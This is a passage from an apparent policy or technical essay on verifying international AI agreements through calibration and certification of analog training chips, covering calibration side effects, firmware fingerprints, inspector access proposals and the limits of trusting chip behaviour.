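The test pulses also age the cells. In the earlier example with rare pulses, a cell receives 0.01 pulses per training step, or about 50 over a run of 5,000 steps. A calibration with 100 pulses per cell would apply twice as many pulses as the whole training run. This is unlikely to wear the cells out, since the endurance classes Beyer and colleagues list start at 10,000 cycles, but it may change the step size the calibration is supposed to measure. If the step shrank by only 0.1% before the next check, the result of the test for a changed learning rate would shift by 15 standard deviations.

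Spreading the test pulses over a random sample of cells would reduce the ageing. If the response varies by 8.9% from pulse to pulse, applying 100 pulses to each of 10,000 cells would give the average response of those cells to within about 0.01%. But if step sizes also varied by 10% from cell to cell, sampling error would make the average for the whole chip uncertain by 0.1%. The verifier could reduce this error by measuring every cell once and then repeatedly checking the same sample for changes, if the sampled cells aged like the others.

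Firmware controls the height and length of the voltage pulses, so an update can change the size of every step without any change to the cells. The certificate should therefore expire whenever the firmware changes. Inspectors could compare a fingerprint of the installed firmware with the one on the certificate, but they would also have to measure the pulses on some chips, because a chip might report a false fingerprint.

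A controller could also detect a calibration sequence and make the chip behave differently during calibration. The general defence is to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work and to compare their results with those from randomly chosen training steps.

Makers may object to these measurements because the parameters reveal how uniform their cells are and how many are faulty. In Cankaya's design, confidential records stay inside the prover's facility, where isolated computers examine a random selection and release only an agreed result. The calibration file could be protected the same way, so that the verifier would learn only whether an update passed. Outside experts could not then review the noise model, so the inspectors' own measurements would matter even more.

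### What access inspectors might have

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with digital chips, but they give an idea of what states might accept. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms that do not exist yet. In their simplest option, foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

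Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. These records would help show that nobody has replaced a certified chip since its calibration. They also note that the prover's staff could accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. For monitoring equipment, they propose using simple designs that both sides have examined and taking apart some devices at random.

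The closest equivalent to calibration is what Cankaya calls memory wiping. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back, to prove that nothing else is stored there. Cankaya estimates that this would interrupt work for tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for storage drives. Calibrating an analog chip would require similar access, because inspectors would have to stop its work, write to its cells and read them. Unlike a memory wipe on a digital chip, it would also leave lasting changes in the cells.

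The proposals differ on whether to rely on chips that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues include options that depend on jointly examined devices or on security features inside AI chips, and they list untrusted suppliers among the unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility for re-running work "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing such chips. Under this proposal, each side uses its own computers, a third party can add another, and no result leaves until they agree.

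Cankaya relies on some analog parts that both sides can inspect, but these are simple optical components, such as fused glass fibres, that inspectors could remove at short notice and take to a laboratory. They are trustworthy because they contain no logic that someone could use to cheat. An analog training chip is different because it has converters, controllers and firmware. Cankaya's rule is that each side should distrust any information-processing chip it did not make, even after inspection.

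The design also depends on exact replay. A statistical check would fit part of the design, because several computers running the same simulator with the same random seed can produce identical verdicts. But they would all use the same noise model, so if its parameters were wrong, they would all produce the same wrong verdict.

### Whether certification solves the trust problem

The best argument that certification can work is that a chip's noise can be measured again, even though the noise in a past update is gone. A verifier who doubts a certificate can choose another chip, ask another laboratory or repeat the test later. The certificate doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its uncertainties are reported honestly and the detection limit accounts for them.

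The verifier may also detect an overstated noise level during training. If the certificate overstates the noise by 10%, honest updates will have an average squared residual of 0.83 instead of 1, about 120 standard deviations too low for a million weights. A prover could hide this by adding artificial noise to the saved weights, but would have to do so at every step that the verifier might check. Readings that bypass the prover's computers would make this much harder.

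The opposing argument is that the verifier no longer has to trust the prover's account of an update but must now trust the laboratory, its instruments and the record of who has handled the chip. Above all, the verifier has to assume that the chip behaves the same way in training as it did during calibration. Repeated measurements can make that assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

How serious this objection is depends on who is being checked. A company that rents out another maker's standard analog chips would find it hard to alter their physical behaviour, so an independent certificate could give its customers reasonable assurance. A state that designs its own chips and controls the factory could build them from the start to pass inspection. Its rivals would need evidence that does not depend on the chips' behaviour, such as the power measurements, staff interviews and whistleblower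 programmes that Baker and colleagues propose.
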